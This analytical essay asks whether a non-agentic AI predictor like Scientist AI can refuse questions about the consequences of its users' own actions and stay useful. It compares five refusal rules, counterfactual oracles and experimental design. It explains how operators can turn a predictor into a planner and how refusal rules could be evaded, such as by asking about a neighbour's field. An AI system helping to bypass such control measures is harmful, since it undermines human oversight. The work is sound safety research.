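# Can a Scientific Predictor Refuse Questions About the Consequences of Its Users' Actions and Stay Useful?

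## How a predictor can be used to plan, and the refusal meant to prevent it

In AI safety research, a predictor is an AI system that returns probabilities for statements about the world and takes no other action, such as sending emails or running experiments. Researchers contrast it with an agent, which chooses actions to reach a goal. They hope that a system without goals has no reason to deceive its users or resist shutdown.

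Someone who wants a particular result can ask a predictor how likely that result is under each action open to them, then take the action with the highest probability. Although the predictor is not itself an agent, it has then supplied much of what an agent needs. One proposed defence is for the system to refuse questions about the consequences of the asker's own possible actions. But scientists, doctors and engineers ask such questions all the time.

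*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a predictor called Scientist AI, which has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the available observations, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine then takes a question with its context, X, and a possible answer, Y, and returns the probability of Y given X based on those theories.

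*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the design by defining the predictor as a function Q that takes a context x and a statement y and returns a number Q(y | x) between 0 and 1. The number approximates a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of prior assumptions and a fixed body of data. The statement must be something that can be true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", but not "Hello!". *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, gives 0.05 as an illustrative answer for the rain statement.

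Before training, the designers sort the data. They enter direct measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that some source made a claim. The predictor has to estimate whether each such claim is true. This should keep it from imitating the people who wrote the text, including their aims. A scaffold of ordinary program code sends queries to the predictor and either releases its estimate or returns a special symbol meaning "no prediction". Much of this remains a plan. The 2026 paper lists what the sorting step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe the work as under way.

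### The planning loop

The operator, the person or organisation that puts questions to the predictor and may act on the answers, can plan with it as follows.

1. List the available actions.
2. For each action, ask for the probability that the goal comes about if one takes it.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Observe what happens and add it to the context.
5. Start again from the new situation.

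Suppose a farmer wants a maize field to yield at least nine tonnes per hectare this season and can water it weekly, twice a week, or whenever a soil sensor reads below a set level. The context given to the predictor includes the soil type, the seed variety, the planting date and the weather so far. The farmer sends three queries, identical except for the schedule, and the predictor returns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 of reaching the target (all figures in this example are made up), so the farmer buys the sensor. Choosing a schedule at random would have given a probability of about 0.47, the average of the three answers, so three short queries raised the farmer's chance of success by about 23 percentage points.

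If the farmer makes three decisions instead of one, at planting, at flowering and while the grain fills, with ten options each time, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sequences. A few lines of code can ask about all of them and sort the answers, which few people would do by hand. The farmer carries out the first step of the best sequence, adds the weather and the state of the crop to the context, and asks about the 100 ways of continuing. Before the final step, the farmer asks about the ten remaining options, bringing the season's total to 1,110 queries. Asking again at each step matters because a sequence that looked best in April may look poor after a wet June.

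Listing every sequence of actions becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. Ten decisions with ten options each give ten billion sequences, so the operator needs a way to find promising ones. A second program could propose candidates for the predictor to score. Bengio and colleagues allow for something close to this in the 2026 paper, noting that a scaffold may also query an untrusted agentic model and that the resulting system may be agentic even if the predictor is not.

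The predictor doesn't need a goal for the loop to work. The operator states the goal in the query, and the preference for high numbers over low ones enters in step 3, outside the predictor. The same three answers can therefore lead to different plans. A plant breeder testing which plants survive drought could choose weekly watering because it gives the crop an 80% chance of falling short. A farmer who finds the sensor too expensive might settle for the option with a probability of 0.5.

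This is why making the predictor honest does not help much here. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest when its answers follow from its data and prior assumptions and are unaffected by their consequences. To get such a predictor, they rule out any training signal that rewards it for the effects of its answers. An honest predictor returns 0.7 for the sensor schedule because 0.7 is its best estimate, and a more accurate estimate gives the operator a better plan.

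In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues break agency down into intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness, and they claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers of runaway agents. They aim for intelligence in their design, try to eliminate goal-directedness and limit affordances to the output of probabilities. The operator of a planning loop supplies the goal and the means to act, so the combined system has all three even though no single part does.

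Even a well-meaning operator could choose a harmful plan, because a query covers only what its author thought to include. The highest-yielding of the farmer's 1,000 sequences might drain a well shared with the neighbours, and a question about yield alone would not reveal this. The 2025 paper raises the more general concern that selecting high-probability plans might mimic the reward maximisation that makes agents risky, and that when a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search may find loopholes in them.

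### What the designers say about misuse

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, warned that a user could turn the system into an agent, intentionally or inadvertently. In their example, a program repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve a goal, then carries out those actions through external code, perhaps with new observations as further input. The effect is much the same as in the farmer's loop, although the question is about an agent's behaviour and the operator need not list the options.

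They return to the point when they explain why the predictor should keep no memory between queries. They write that feeding its outputs and fresh observations back into the next query is how one would turn it into an agent, which they want to avoid wherever the system is supposed to be purely non-agentic. But even if the predictor has no memory, an operator who keeps records can include the whole history in the context of each new query, as the farmer did.

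They propose a guardrail that estimates the harm an answer would cause and blocks the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. They add that technical measures alone will not be enough, and that regulation and treaties will also be needed.

The 2026 paper is more explicit about what it leaves out. Its main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers, even with the guardrail in place, raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount. The argument is that a predictor would have to misjudge many risks in a coordinated way to bring about such a harm, that such predictors are rare, and that training does not directly favour them. Bengio and colleagues exclude from this argument misuse by people who intentionally deploy an honest predictor in harmful ways, and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of it. LawZero's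 accompanying statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats both exclusions and adds that LawZero is currently researching agentic extensions.

That seems a fair way to limit a proof, but it doesn't address the planning loop, which uses correct answers and doesn't depend on anyone misjudging risks.

In this design, the designers cannot leave knowledge of consequences out of the predictor. The 2026 paper requires training to cover questions about what would follow if the system released a given answer, and the guardrail depends on the predictor's answers to those questions. The system therefore keeps the ability to predict the results of actions, and a refusal has to take effect in the scaffold, at the point of release.

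### Seeing, doing, and whose action it is

To say which questions such a refusal would cover, one needs a distinction from the theory of causation, between seeing and doing.

A low barometer reading is evidence of rain. Suppose it rains on 30% of all days, but on 80% of days when the barometer reads low. Someone who looks at the barometer and sees a low reading should put the chance of rain at 80%. Someone who opens the case and pushes the needle down should still put the chance of rain at 30%, because moving the needle doesn't affect the weather.

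The figure of 0.8 is an associational prediction, the probability of an outcome among cases where one merely observes a variable to have a value. The usual notation is P(Y | X). The figure of 0.3 is an interventional prediction, the probability of the outcome if someone sets the variable from outside, written P(Y | do(X)). *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) works through the barometer case and reaches the same conclusion: the probability of any given weather after one sets the barometer is just the ordinary probability of that weather. (*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) uses the example too, but puts the probability of rain after someone sets the needle low at zero. That is a slip, since moving the needle does not prevent rain either.)

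Formally, one computes the effects of setting a variable by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, deleting every arrow that points into that variable, and calculating the probabilities from what remains. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates the deletion with a sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry, but not if they turned it on themselves.

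A farmer deciding how much to water needs the interventional prediction. Farms may water heavily because the summer is dry, and a dry summer also cuts yields, so the records could make heavy watering look worse than it is. Statisticians call this confounding, where a common cause of the action and the outcome makes the associational and interventional predictions differ.

An action-conditional query asks what would happen if someone took a stated action. It is an own-action query if the asker could take the action, and a third-party query if someone else takes it. "If I water twice a week, will my field reach nine tonnes?" is an own-action query. The same question about a stranger's farm is a third-party query. The wording alone may not show which kind a query is. For example, a question about "the maize farm at this address" is an own-action query if the asker runs that farm.

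A refusal rule is a stated criterion for when a system returns no answer. Under the rule considered here, the scaffold would return "no prediction" for every own-action query, whatever its subject, though one could draw the line in several other places. This rule is stricter than what LawZero describes. In one LawZero example, the scaffold withholds the answer to a query that begins "If I do {X, Y, Z}" because releasing it would be too likely to cause harm. A harmless query in the same form would still be answered. Under the stricter rule, the farmer gets "no prediction" for all three queries, so step 3 of the loop has nothing to rank.

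### The apparent dilemma

If the refusal works, it does so by withholding the number that ranks one action above another. Much of applied science exists to produce that number. In listing what a Scientist AI would be good for, Fornasiere and colleagues ask whether a drug will treat a lung disease, whether a policy will decrease carbon emissions and whether a spacecraft will reach orbit. For a doctor who can prescribe the drug, or a ministry that can adopt the policy, these are own-action queries. Research relies on them too. In the cycle that Bengio and colleagues sketched in 2025, the system predicts what the outcome of an experiment would be if someone performed it.

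The answers that permit planning therefore appear to be the same ones that let people act on scientific knowledge. Any operator with a goal can use a system that gives these answers as the core of a planner, but if the system withholds them, it may be of little use to anyone deciding what to do, even if it describes the world very well. The choice is this stark only if three separate claims are all true.

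One claim is that science needs the predictor to answer questions about the consequences of its users' actions. Scientists clearly ask such questions, but it is less clear how much they would lose by having to answer them another way. A predictor that only weighed theories and explained past data might still be very useful, with people choosing the experiments. The loss could also be much larger in some fields than in others.

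Refusal also has to keep the answers from the operator. The farmer might be able to work out the missing 0.7 from answers that the rule permits, or get it by asking about a neighbour with the same soil. The rule would then inconvenience people who ask openly and do little to stop a determined planner.

The remaining claim is that there is no better rule for deciding which questions to refuse. A ban on questions about the user's own actions treats a farmer's question about irrigation like a question about something dangerous, because the ban depends on whose action it is, not on what the action might do. A system that withheld answers according to expected harm, or according to who was asking, could answer the farmer. If a rule of that sort can work, there is much less reason to refuse all questions about users' own actions, even if scientists do need the answers and refusal does keep them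 from the operator.

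## Five rules for deciding which questions to refuse

A ban on own-action queries is only one way to limit what a predictor tells its users. A system could also refuse according to the type of prediction, the subject of the question or the harm an answer might do. Or it could answer everything, but on the assumption that nobody will see the answer. The five rules are:

- Own-action rule: return "no prediction" for every own-action query.
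- Interventional rule: return "no prediction" if the correct answer is an interventional prediction, P(Y | do(X)), whoever or whatever would set X.
- Behaviour rule: return "no prediction" if the query asks what a person, an organisation or an AI system would do.
- No-influence rule: answer every query, but give the probability that would hold if nobody saw the answer.
- Harm rule: return "no prediction" if, by the system's own estimate, releasing the answer would raise the odds of some specified harm by a set amount or more.

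### Refusing questions about actions

No published proposal appears to adopt the own-action rule as a blanket ban. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) perhaps come closest in spirit in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a study of how to use language models safely as predictors of the world. They warn against always picking the action for which the predictor forecasts the most happy people. If the predictor only forecasts what cameras will show, an operator who does this could easily end up in a world where people merely look happy on camera. They then set direct planning aside and consider what else a predictor could safely be used for. However, they only advise operators about what to ask, and do not propose enforcing that advice by having the predictor refuse questions.

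Some researchers have taken it for granted that users will ask about the consequences of their own actions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. In one example, an operator asks which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, and so which of several possible actions would turn out best. Funding only the recommended project would leave nothing to compare it with, so they suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The oracle must choose from a fixed list of permitted answers, a restriction that is meant to stop it from manipulating the operator but doesn't stop the operator from using its answers to plan.

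The interventional rule seems to have no advocate either. Its one advantage is that it applies no matter who is asking, so the farmer couldn't get a refused number by asking about a neighbour's field. But it covers far more than planning. "Would this beam bend less if it were thicker?" is about the effect of setting a variable from outside, and so is "Would the tides be weaker if the Moon were further away?", although nobody can move the Moon. The rule would also allow associational predictions, which are the ones that confounding makes misleading.

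In Scientist AI, this rule, like any other refusal, could apply only at the point of release, since the predictor has to learn the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues have it treat a released answer as set from outside, so the answer may change its estimates about the future but not about the past. As with the barometer, a high forecast of rain from the system is evidence that clouds were gathering, but an output that someone set to "high" by hand is not. To teach the predictor this difference, they suggest creating toy situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the training data.

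### LawZero's two constraints

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested how the public might use Scientist AI. They expect that access will need to be restricted and regulated, but they are optimistic that a safe public interface may need only two constraints. Users would have to ask their questions in "fact mode", and they could not ask about the behaviour of agents. A second instance of the system would filter out questions about agents and any others whose answers were likely to cause significant harm. This combines the behaviour rule with the harm rule. The suggestion takes up one paragraph of a non-technical overview, so it is better read as a general direction than as a specification.

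Fact mode uses the designers' division of the training data into facts and claims. A user asks whether a statement such as "This drug dissolves kidney stones" is true, not what some source would say. This matters because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, one could in principle recover an ordinary language model's next-word probabilities from a predictor of this kind. An interface that let people ask what an author would write next could therefore bring back the imitation of human writers that the design is meant to avoid.

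Fact mode is not enough by itself. Fornasiere and colleagues give an example of a forbidden question that begins with "factually" and asks what an expert chemist in the user's position would do to make an illegal drug. That question may well have a true answer, which would amount to instructions. The ban on questions about agents is meant to block such questions. It also stops the program described earlier, which keeps asking what an agent would do and then does it.

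It does not block the farmer's planning loop. The farmer states one of the three watering schedules in each query and asks only about the maize, not about what anyone would do. A harm filter has no obvious reason to block a question about nine tonnes of maize, so the farmer gets the same three probabilities as before. The two constraints therefore stop users from asking the system for a plan, but let them ask it to compare plans that they or a second program have already made. The own-action rule has the opposite gap. Under that rule, the system would answer a question about what an expert would do, because the question is about someone's behaviour rather than the consequences of an action.

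The questions about the lung drug and the spacecraft, two of the uses that Fornasiere and colleagues advertise, seem to satisfy the constraints easily. Their question about whether a policy will decrease carbon emissions is harder, because the answer depends on how drivers and companies respond. On a strict reading, the ban on questions about agents covers any question that can only be answered by predicting people's behaviour, so the system should refuse this one. The drug question has a milder version of the same problem, because the drug's effect depends partly on whether patients keep taking it.

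A looser reading would forbid only questions that ask for the behaviour itself. LawZero presumably intends something like this, because the same text describes a model that should explain everything from the motion of particles to human and AI behaviour. The text also lists safety checks such as whether steering left will avoid a collision, which is an own-action query if the driver or the car's software asks it. The looser reading allows the policy question and any other question about the effects of people's reactions.

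The word "agent" is no clearer. Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. The controller on the farmer's irrigation pump, which runs the pump to keep the soil above a set moisture level, might then count as a weak agent. Refusing to predict how often the pump will run in July would be strange, but the text contains no boundary that settles whether the controller counts as an agent.

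Hubinger and colleagues see predicting people as close to the main reason to use a predictive model, rather than something to forbid. They imagine telling a model that a researcher has started a project and asking what one would observe a year later, which requires the model to predict the researcher's work in between. They worry more that the model will end up predicting another AI system, possibly a malicious one, and much of their advice is about making sure it predicts humans instead. LawZero's second constraint would bar members of the public from using a predictor to predict people in this way.

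The harm rule is the only one of the five with an exact published definition for a system like this. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold compare the predicted odds of harm if it releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. The subject of the question and who asks it matter only if they change that comparison.

### Answering as if nobody will see the answer

The no-influence rule addresses a different problem, which is that people who act on a prediction may change the thing it was about. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. Fornasiere and colleagues list several older names for it, including self-fulfilling prophecy in sociology and reflexivity in economics.

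Share prices are the usual example. Hubinger and colleagues describe a trusted model whose prediction of a market fall leads people to sell, causing the fall. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out that traders who hear a price forecast will act on it, which may instead make the forecast wrong, even if it would have been right had nobody heard it.

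A self-fulfilling forecast is more worrying than a wrong one because the same question may have several. If forecasting a rise in the market would cause a rise, and forecasting a fall would cause a fall, then either forecast would be accurate, and the choice between them determines what the market does. Hubinger and colleagues fear that a model optimising for accuracy would favour futures that are easy to predict, which are not generally good.

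Armstrong and O'Rourke designed what they call a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. They make the pessimistic assumption that the oracle is a highly capable system that maximises its reward and would manipulate its users if that paid. It works like this:

1. Someone asks the oracle for the value of a quantity F, and it produces an answer, o.
2. A random event with a small probability, called an erasure, determines whether anyone will see the answer.
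3. If there is an erasure, nobody sees it. An automatic system waits until the true value of F is known and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². Because the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it does best by reporting the expected value of F given an erasure. Manipulating readers cannot increase its reward, which is fixed at zero whenever someone reads the answer.

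One test of the idea used a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. If the prediction was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict what each company would earn if nobody saw the prediction, so its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the public ones. For example, it learned to predict 6 for a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction, but once that prediction was public, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

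Bengio and colleagues deal with performative prediction differently. They want a released answer, q, to remain correct after its release, which they write as

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

In the company example, the same condition is q = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6q, so q = 10.5. This is the only forecast that comes true when published, and it is far above the counterfactual oracle's 6.

Sometimes several answers meet this condition, and the scaffold has to choose. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the answer that commits least about the future. Bengio and colleagues would also let the scaffold choose the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. That criterion does take consequences into account, but they require it to be explicit and open to audit.

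There may also be no such answer. Suppose a bridge has a 30% chance of failing this winter if left alone and a 1% chance if repaired, and the council will order repairs if the forecast is 10% or more. Any published forecast of 10% or more will lead to repairs and so be too high, while any lower forecast will lead to no repairs and so be too low. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold release the number closest to being consistent, which here is 10%. Under the no-influence rule the system would forecast 30%, which seems more useful to the council. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because someone acted on them.

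The essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a purer case. A machine predicts people's choices with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob does the opposite of whatever prediction he is shown, so no prediction shown to him can be accurate. Under the no-influence rule, the machine would report what Bob would have done if he hadn't seen the prediction, and under the behaviour rule it would refuse to answer.

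None of this changes the planning loop. The farmer asks, "If I water according to the sensor, will the field reach nine tonnes?" An answer can affect the yield only through what the farmer does after reading it, and the question already specifies that. So the three probabilities and the ranking are the same whether or not anyone sees them.

The rule does make a difference if the farmer asks only, "Will my field reach nine tonnes?" Suppose the farmer would pick a schedule at random without advice but would use the sensor after seeing the three probabilities. The no-influence answer is then about 0.47, but a farmer who has seen all three probabilities has a 0.7 chance of reaching nine tonnes. The rule removes the effect of the answer but keeps the effect of the asker's action, which a planner needs to know.

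The counterfactual oracle depends on someone taking the action. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that asking it whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if people actually test the treatment when its answer is erased. Otherwise the automatic system has nothing to compare the answer with.

Later versions of the idea don't require real erasures. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for its calculations. The designers of Scientist AI proposed in 2025 that the query itself state the assumption that the system's answer will be deleted immediately or that some fixed precaution will follow. They noted that if the assumption flatly contradicts the training data, its probability is zero, so the conditional probability is undefined and any answer would count as correct. They also proposed using a second instance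 of the system to check whether showing the answer to people could cause harm.

Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about making a model predict worlds in which people ignore its output. Ignoring a powerful predictor would be odd, so a model asked to assume it might predict a world in which something had gone badly wrong, such as a deceptive AI having taken control. They think it would help if people committed in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produced a certain value, since that would explain why an answer was ignored. But other predictors may exist, and people would still read their output.

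Two of Hubinger's co-authors, Rubi and Johannes, work through that last problem in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Two companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own answer but that people will see the other's, so each adjusts to the other until both arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast. A single oracle can have the same problem if its operators respond to an erased answer by asking the question again in different words. These are serious obstacles to preventing self-fulfilling predictions, but solving them would not change the farmer's three numbers.

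Some researchers would instead limit the form of the oracle's answers or the field it covers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) mentions oracles that answer only "yes" or "no", and considers oracles built only for mathematics. The farmer could use a yes-or-no oracle by asking whether each schedule's chance of success is above 0.6. A mathematical oracle would not help with maize, drugs or bridges.

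### Six questions under the five rules

The rules differ most clearly on particular questions. In the questions used here, the doctor asking about "my patient" has not yet decided whether to give the drug, and the trial assigned the drug at random.

| Question | Own-action | Interventional | Behaviour | No-influence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain in Montreal on January 1st, 2030? | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
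| Does this drug treat this disease? | Refuse if the asker could give it | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Will it help my patient tomorrow? | Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| What share of patients recovered in the trial that assigned it? | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Will this bridge design hold 40 tonnes? | Refuse if the asker could have it built | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |
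| What would an expert do in my position? | Answer | Depends on the reading | Refuse | Answer | Depends on the subject |

Every rule allows the rain question, because nobody can do anything about the weather in Montreal, and the trial question, because it is about what happened to a particular group in the past. But random assignment removes confounding, so the share who recovered is also an estimate of what giving the drug does. A doctor who cannot get an answer about the drug in general can still get one about the trial, and may find it nearly as useful.

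The two drug questions show how much the own-action rule depends on who is asking. A historian of medicine could find out whether the drug works, but a lung specialist could not. Under the harm rule, both could normally get the answer.

The interventional rule would refuse to predict whether a bridge design will hold 40 tonnes, because that means predicting whether the bridge would stand if someone put 40 tonnes on it, which is P(stands | do(load = 40)). If the design already exists in many places, an engineer could ask instead what share of those bridges have carried that load. A new design has no such cases to observe, though that is when a prediction would be most useful.

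The interventional rule allows the expert question if it asks what experts usually do in such cases, because the answer is an associational prediction. If it asks what would happen if an expert took the asker's place, the system should refuse, because the question is about a change to the world. Under the harm rule, the decision depends on the expert's field. The system would answer a question about treating kidney stones, but presumably not LawZero's question about making an illegal drug.

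### What counts as an action, as one's own, and as possible

The own-action rule has three vague terms, and it can become much stricter or much weaker depending on how the designers read them.

The bridge question asks about the strength of a design and doesn't state an action. But a design's strength is a matter of what happens when someone applies a load, just as solubility is a matter of what happens when someone adds water. If facts like these count as action-conditional, the system has to withhold much of what is in an engineering handbook. If the rule applies only to questions with an explicit "if I", whether the system answers depends on how the question is worded. Inaction is also hard to classify. "What will happen to this field if I don't water it?" looks like an own-action query, since not watering is one of the farmer's options, but the farmer may only be asking for a forecast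 of the season.

It is also unclear which actions count as the asker's own. A farm manager tells other people to do the watering, an engineer draws a bridge that a council may or may not build, and a minister needs a vote in parliament. A rule that covers only what askers do themselves would leave out most decisions in an organisation, but one that covers everything they could persuade or pay others to do might extend to almost any human action. In either case, the scaffold would need information about what the asker controls.

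The hardest term to define may be "possible", because what people can do changes over time. "If I had planted two weeks earlier, would the field have reached nine tonnes?" concerns an action that nobody can take any more, so the rule permits it, but the farmer can use the answer next spring. Designers could have the predictor estimate the chance that the asker will be able to take the action, and refuse if it is above some cut-off. They would then have to decide how far ahead to look. If they considered only the next month, a medical student who asked in May whether a drug treats a disease could get an answer, but be refused the same question after qualifying as a doctor in July.

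## Choosing experiments requires predicting their results

An experiment is an action, so scientists who want a predictor to help them choose experiments will send it own-action queries. Statisticians have a theory of how to choose experiments, which specifies where the choice requires predictions.

The theory dates to 1956, when the statistician Lindley used Claude Shannon's work on information to measure how much people can expect to learn from an experiment. Lindley had in mind experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* (2004), Lindley later made this measure part of a more general theory, in which experimenters choose the experiment with the highest expected utility and may value other things besides information.

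### Expected information gain

Suppose part of the farmer's maize is turning yellow. Either the soil is short of nitrogen or a disease is attacking the roots, and the farmer thinks both are equally likely. The farmer has time for one test on a narrow strip of the field, and could either spread nitrogen on the strip or water it less, then see whether it turns green again. The probabilities below are made up.

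| Test | Strip turns green if nitrogen is short | Strip turns green if roots are diseased | Strip turns green overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread nitrogen | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Water less | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Shannon measured uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The farmer starts with one bit of uncertainty about the cause. If the strip turns green after the farmer spreads nitrogen, the probability of a nitrogen shortage rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and if it stays yellow, the probability falls to 0.1. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the farmer can expect to gain about 0.53 bits. Watering less would move the probability only to 0.6 or 0.4, a gain of about 0.03 bits. The nitrogen test is therefore about 18 times as informative.

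The last column of the table is the same for both tests, so a predictor that predicted only how likely each strip was to turn green would give the farmer no reason to prefer either test. The farmer needs a separate prediction under each explanation to see how the tests differ.

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the field, give the general formula for the expected information gain, or EIG. With T for a theory, e for an experiment and y for its result, it can take this form:

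EIG(e) = Σ P(T) × P(y | T, do(e)) × log₂ [P(y | T, do(e)) / P(y | do(e))]

The sum runs over every combination of theory and result. The "do" here expresses the assumption that choosing an experiment doesn't change the probabilities of the theories. Rainforth and colleagues make the same assumption, though they don't write the "do". The farmer's decision to spread nitrogen isn't evidence about the soil, just as pushing down a barometer needle isn't evidence about the weather.

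The term P(y | T, do(e)) is an interventional prediction about an action the asker is considering. The formula can be rewritten to compare beliefs about the theories before and after the experiment, as in the maize calculation, but it still requires this prediction. One has to average over the possible results, and updating on a result requires knowing how probable it was under each theory. Under the own-action rule, the scaffold would refuse all four of the farmer's questions about what would happen in the strip under each explanation.

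Experimenters often run several experiments in a row. In the standard method, they run the experiment with the highest expected information gain, update their beliefs and choose again. This is the planning loop with information as the goal instead of nine tonnes of maize. Rainforth and colleagues point out that this method is short-sighted because it ignores how a choice made now can affect how much later experiments reveal, and they describe newer methods that look ahead. They also note that the whole problem can be modelled as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent choosing actions for reward, with information gain as the reward.

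### How Scientist AI would choose experiments

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. The system starts from data, forms competing theories, and proposes experiments that would help distinguish between the theories. People carry out or simulate the experiments, and the results go back into the data.

There are usually far too many possible experiments to list, and calculating the gain from even one can take a lot of computation. A common way to estimate it is to simulate N pairs of a theory and a result, then draw M further theories for each pair to estimate how likely that result was overall. With N = 10,000 and M = 100, this requires computing a million probabilities for a single experiment. Bengio and colleagues would train one neural network to estimate the gain directly and another to propose experiments.

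They would produce training data for the estimator like this:

1. Sample a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the network that proposes experiments.
2. Sample a theory relevant to that experiment, giving more probable theories a higher chance.
3. Sample a result on the assumption that the theory is correct and that someone performs the experiment.
4. Use the predictor to compute the logarithm in the EIG formula, and train the estimator to output that number.

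The number for the nitrogen test under the shortage theory is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85, if the strip turns green and log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32, if it stays yellow. The strip stays yellow in one sample out of ten, so the average is about 0.53. An estimator that learns the average over many samples can then estimate the expected gain from a new experiment without simulating its results.

The network that proposes experiments is a GFlowNet (generative flow network), which learns to produce items with a probability that rises with their score. It would propose informative experiments more often, but not always the best one. If the probabilities were proportional to the gains, it would propose the nitrogen test about 95% of the time.

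Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail to stop a system that designs experiments from proposing dangerous or unethical ones. They also warn that the system might tamper with the sources of its information gain. They suggest ruling such tampering out of the experiment's scope and having the system treat its own computations as outside the imagined world, so that it doesn't plan to alter its own code.

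The interventional prediction is in step 3, where neither the scientist nor anyone else outside the system needs to see it.

### Releasing the experiment without the prediction

This suggests a compromise in which the system makes interventional predictions internally and the scaffold releases only the recommended experiment. Bengio and colleagues don't propose hiding the predictions, but their design would make this easy because the second network outputs experiments, not probabilities. Rainforth and colleagues describe a similar existing method, deep adaptive design, in which researchers train a network on simulated experiments before the real ones begin. The network then takes the results so far and returns the next experiment almost instantly, without a forecast.

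A recommendation alone could in principle reveal a lot. Naming one experiment out of 1,000 can convey up to about 10 bits of information, roughly as much as the three probabilities the system refused to give the farmer for the watering schedules, rounded to one decimal place. How much it actually reveals depends on how the system chose the experiment.

If the system chose the nitrogen test for its information gain, the farmer learns that the result should help to separate the two explanations, but not which result to expect. If the 0.9 and the 0.1 changed places, the gain would still be 0.53 bits and the recommendation would be the same. (Most farmers could guess which way round they go, but that is knowledge they already have.)

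The watering schedules show the difference between acting to learn and acting to bring something about. Suppose the farmer only wants to learn which schedules would reach nine tonnes this season. Suppose also that the harvest settles the question for the schedule used and is no guide to the others. The expected gain is then just the uncertainty about the result:

| Schedule | Chance of nine tonnes | Expected information gain |
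|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.2 | 0.72 bits |
| Twice a week | 0.5 | 1.00 bit |
| Soil sensor | 0.7 | 0.88 bits |

The system would recommend watering twice a week, because that is where the result is hardest to predict. A farmer who took this as advice on how to get a good harvest would have a 0.5 chance of success instead of 0.7. The scaffold would have to hide the information gains, though, because a gain of 0.88 bits means the probability is either 0.7 or 0.3, and anyone who knows a little about irrigation could probably tell which.

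The compromise fails completely if the operator can choose what the system optimises. Lindley's general theory allows any utility, including tonnes of maize. With that utility, the "recommended experiment" would be the soil sensor. The farmer would have the same plan as before without seeing any probabilities, because a planner only needs to know which action ranks highest. The designers would therefore have to fix the objective as information gain.

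Even then, the operator decides what to learn about. Rainforth and colleagues note that this target could be the point at which a function reaches its maximum, which is the idea behind the widely used technique of Bayesian optimisation. A farmer could ask for the experiments that would reveal most about which schedule gives the highest yield. The predictor would recommend each experiment for what it would reveal, and after enough seasons the farmer would know the best schedule.

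But the farmer would have needed those seasons, and the land, to find out, whereas the original planning loop took three short queries. Under the compromise, operators can still learn the consequences of their actions, but only as fast as they can run real experiments. That is a real obstacle to a plan that can be tried only once, or that other people would notice during a rehearsal. It is much less of an obstacle for a laboratory that can run thousands of tests a day.

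Scientists would also lose a chance to catch the system's mistakes. Rainforth and colleagues stress that the method is only as good as the underlying model, and that it can go badly wrong if no version of the model matches reality. An agronomist who sees a prediction of 0.9 can recognize it as absurd, but can't do so if the scaffold shows only "spread nitrogen on the strip". The scaffold could release the predictions after the experiment, which would at least let people check the system's record, but a farmer could use them to plan the next season.

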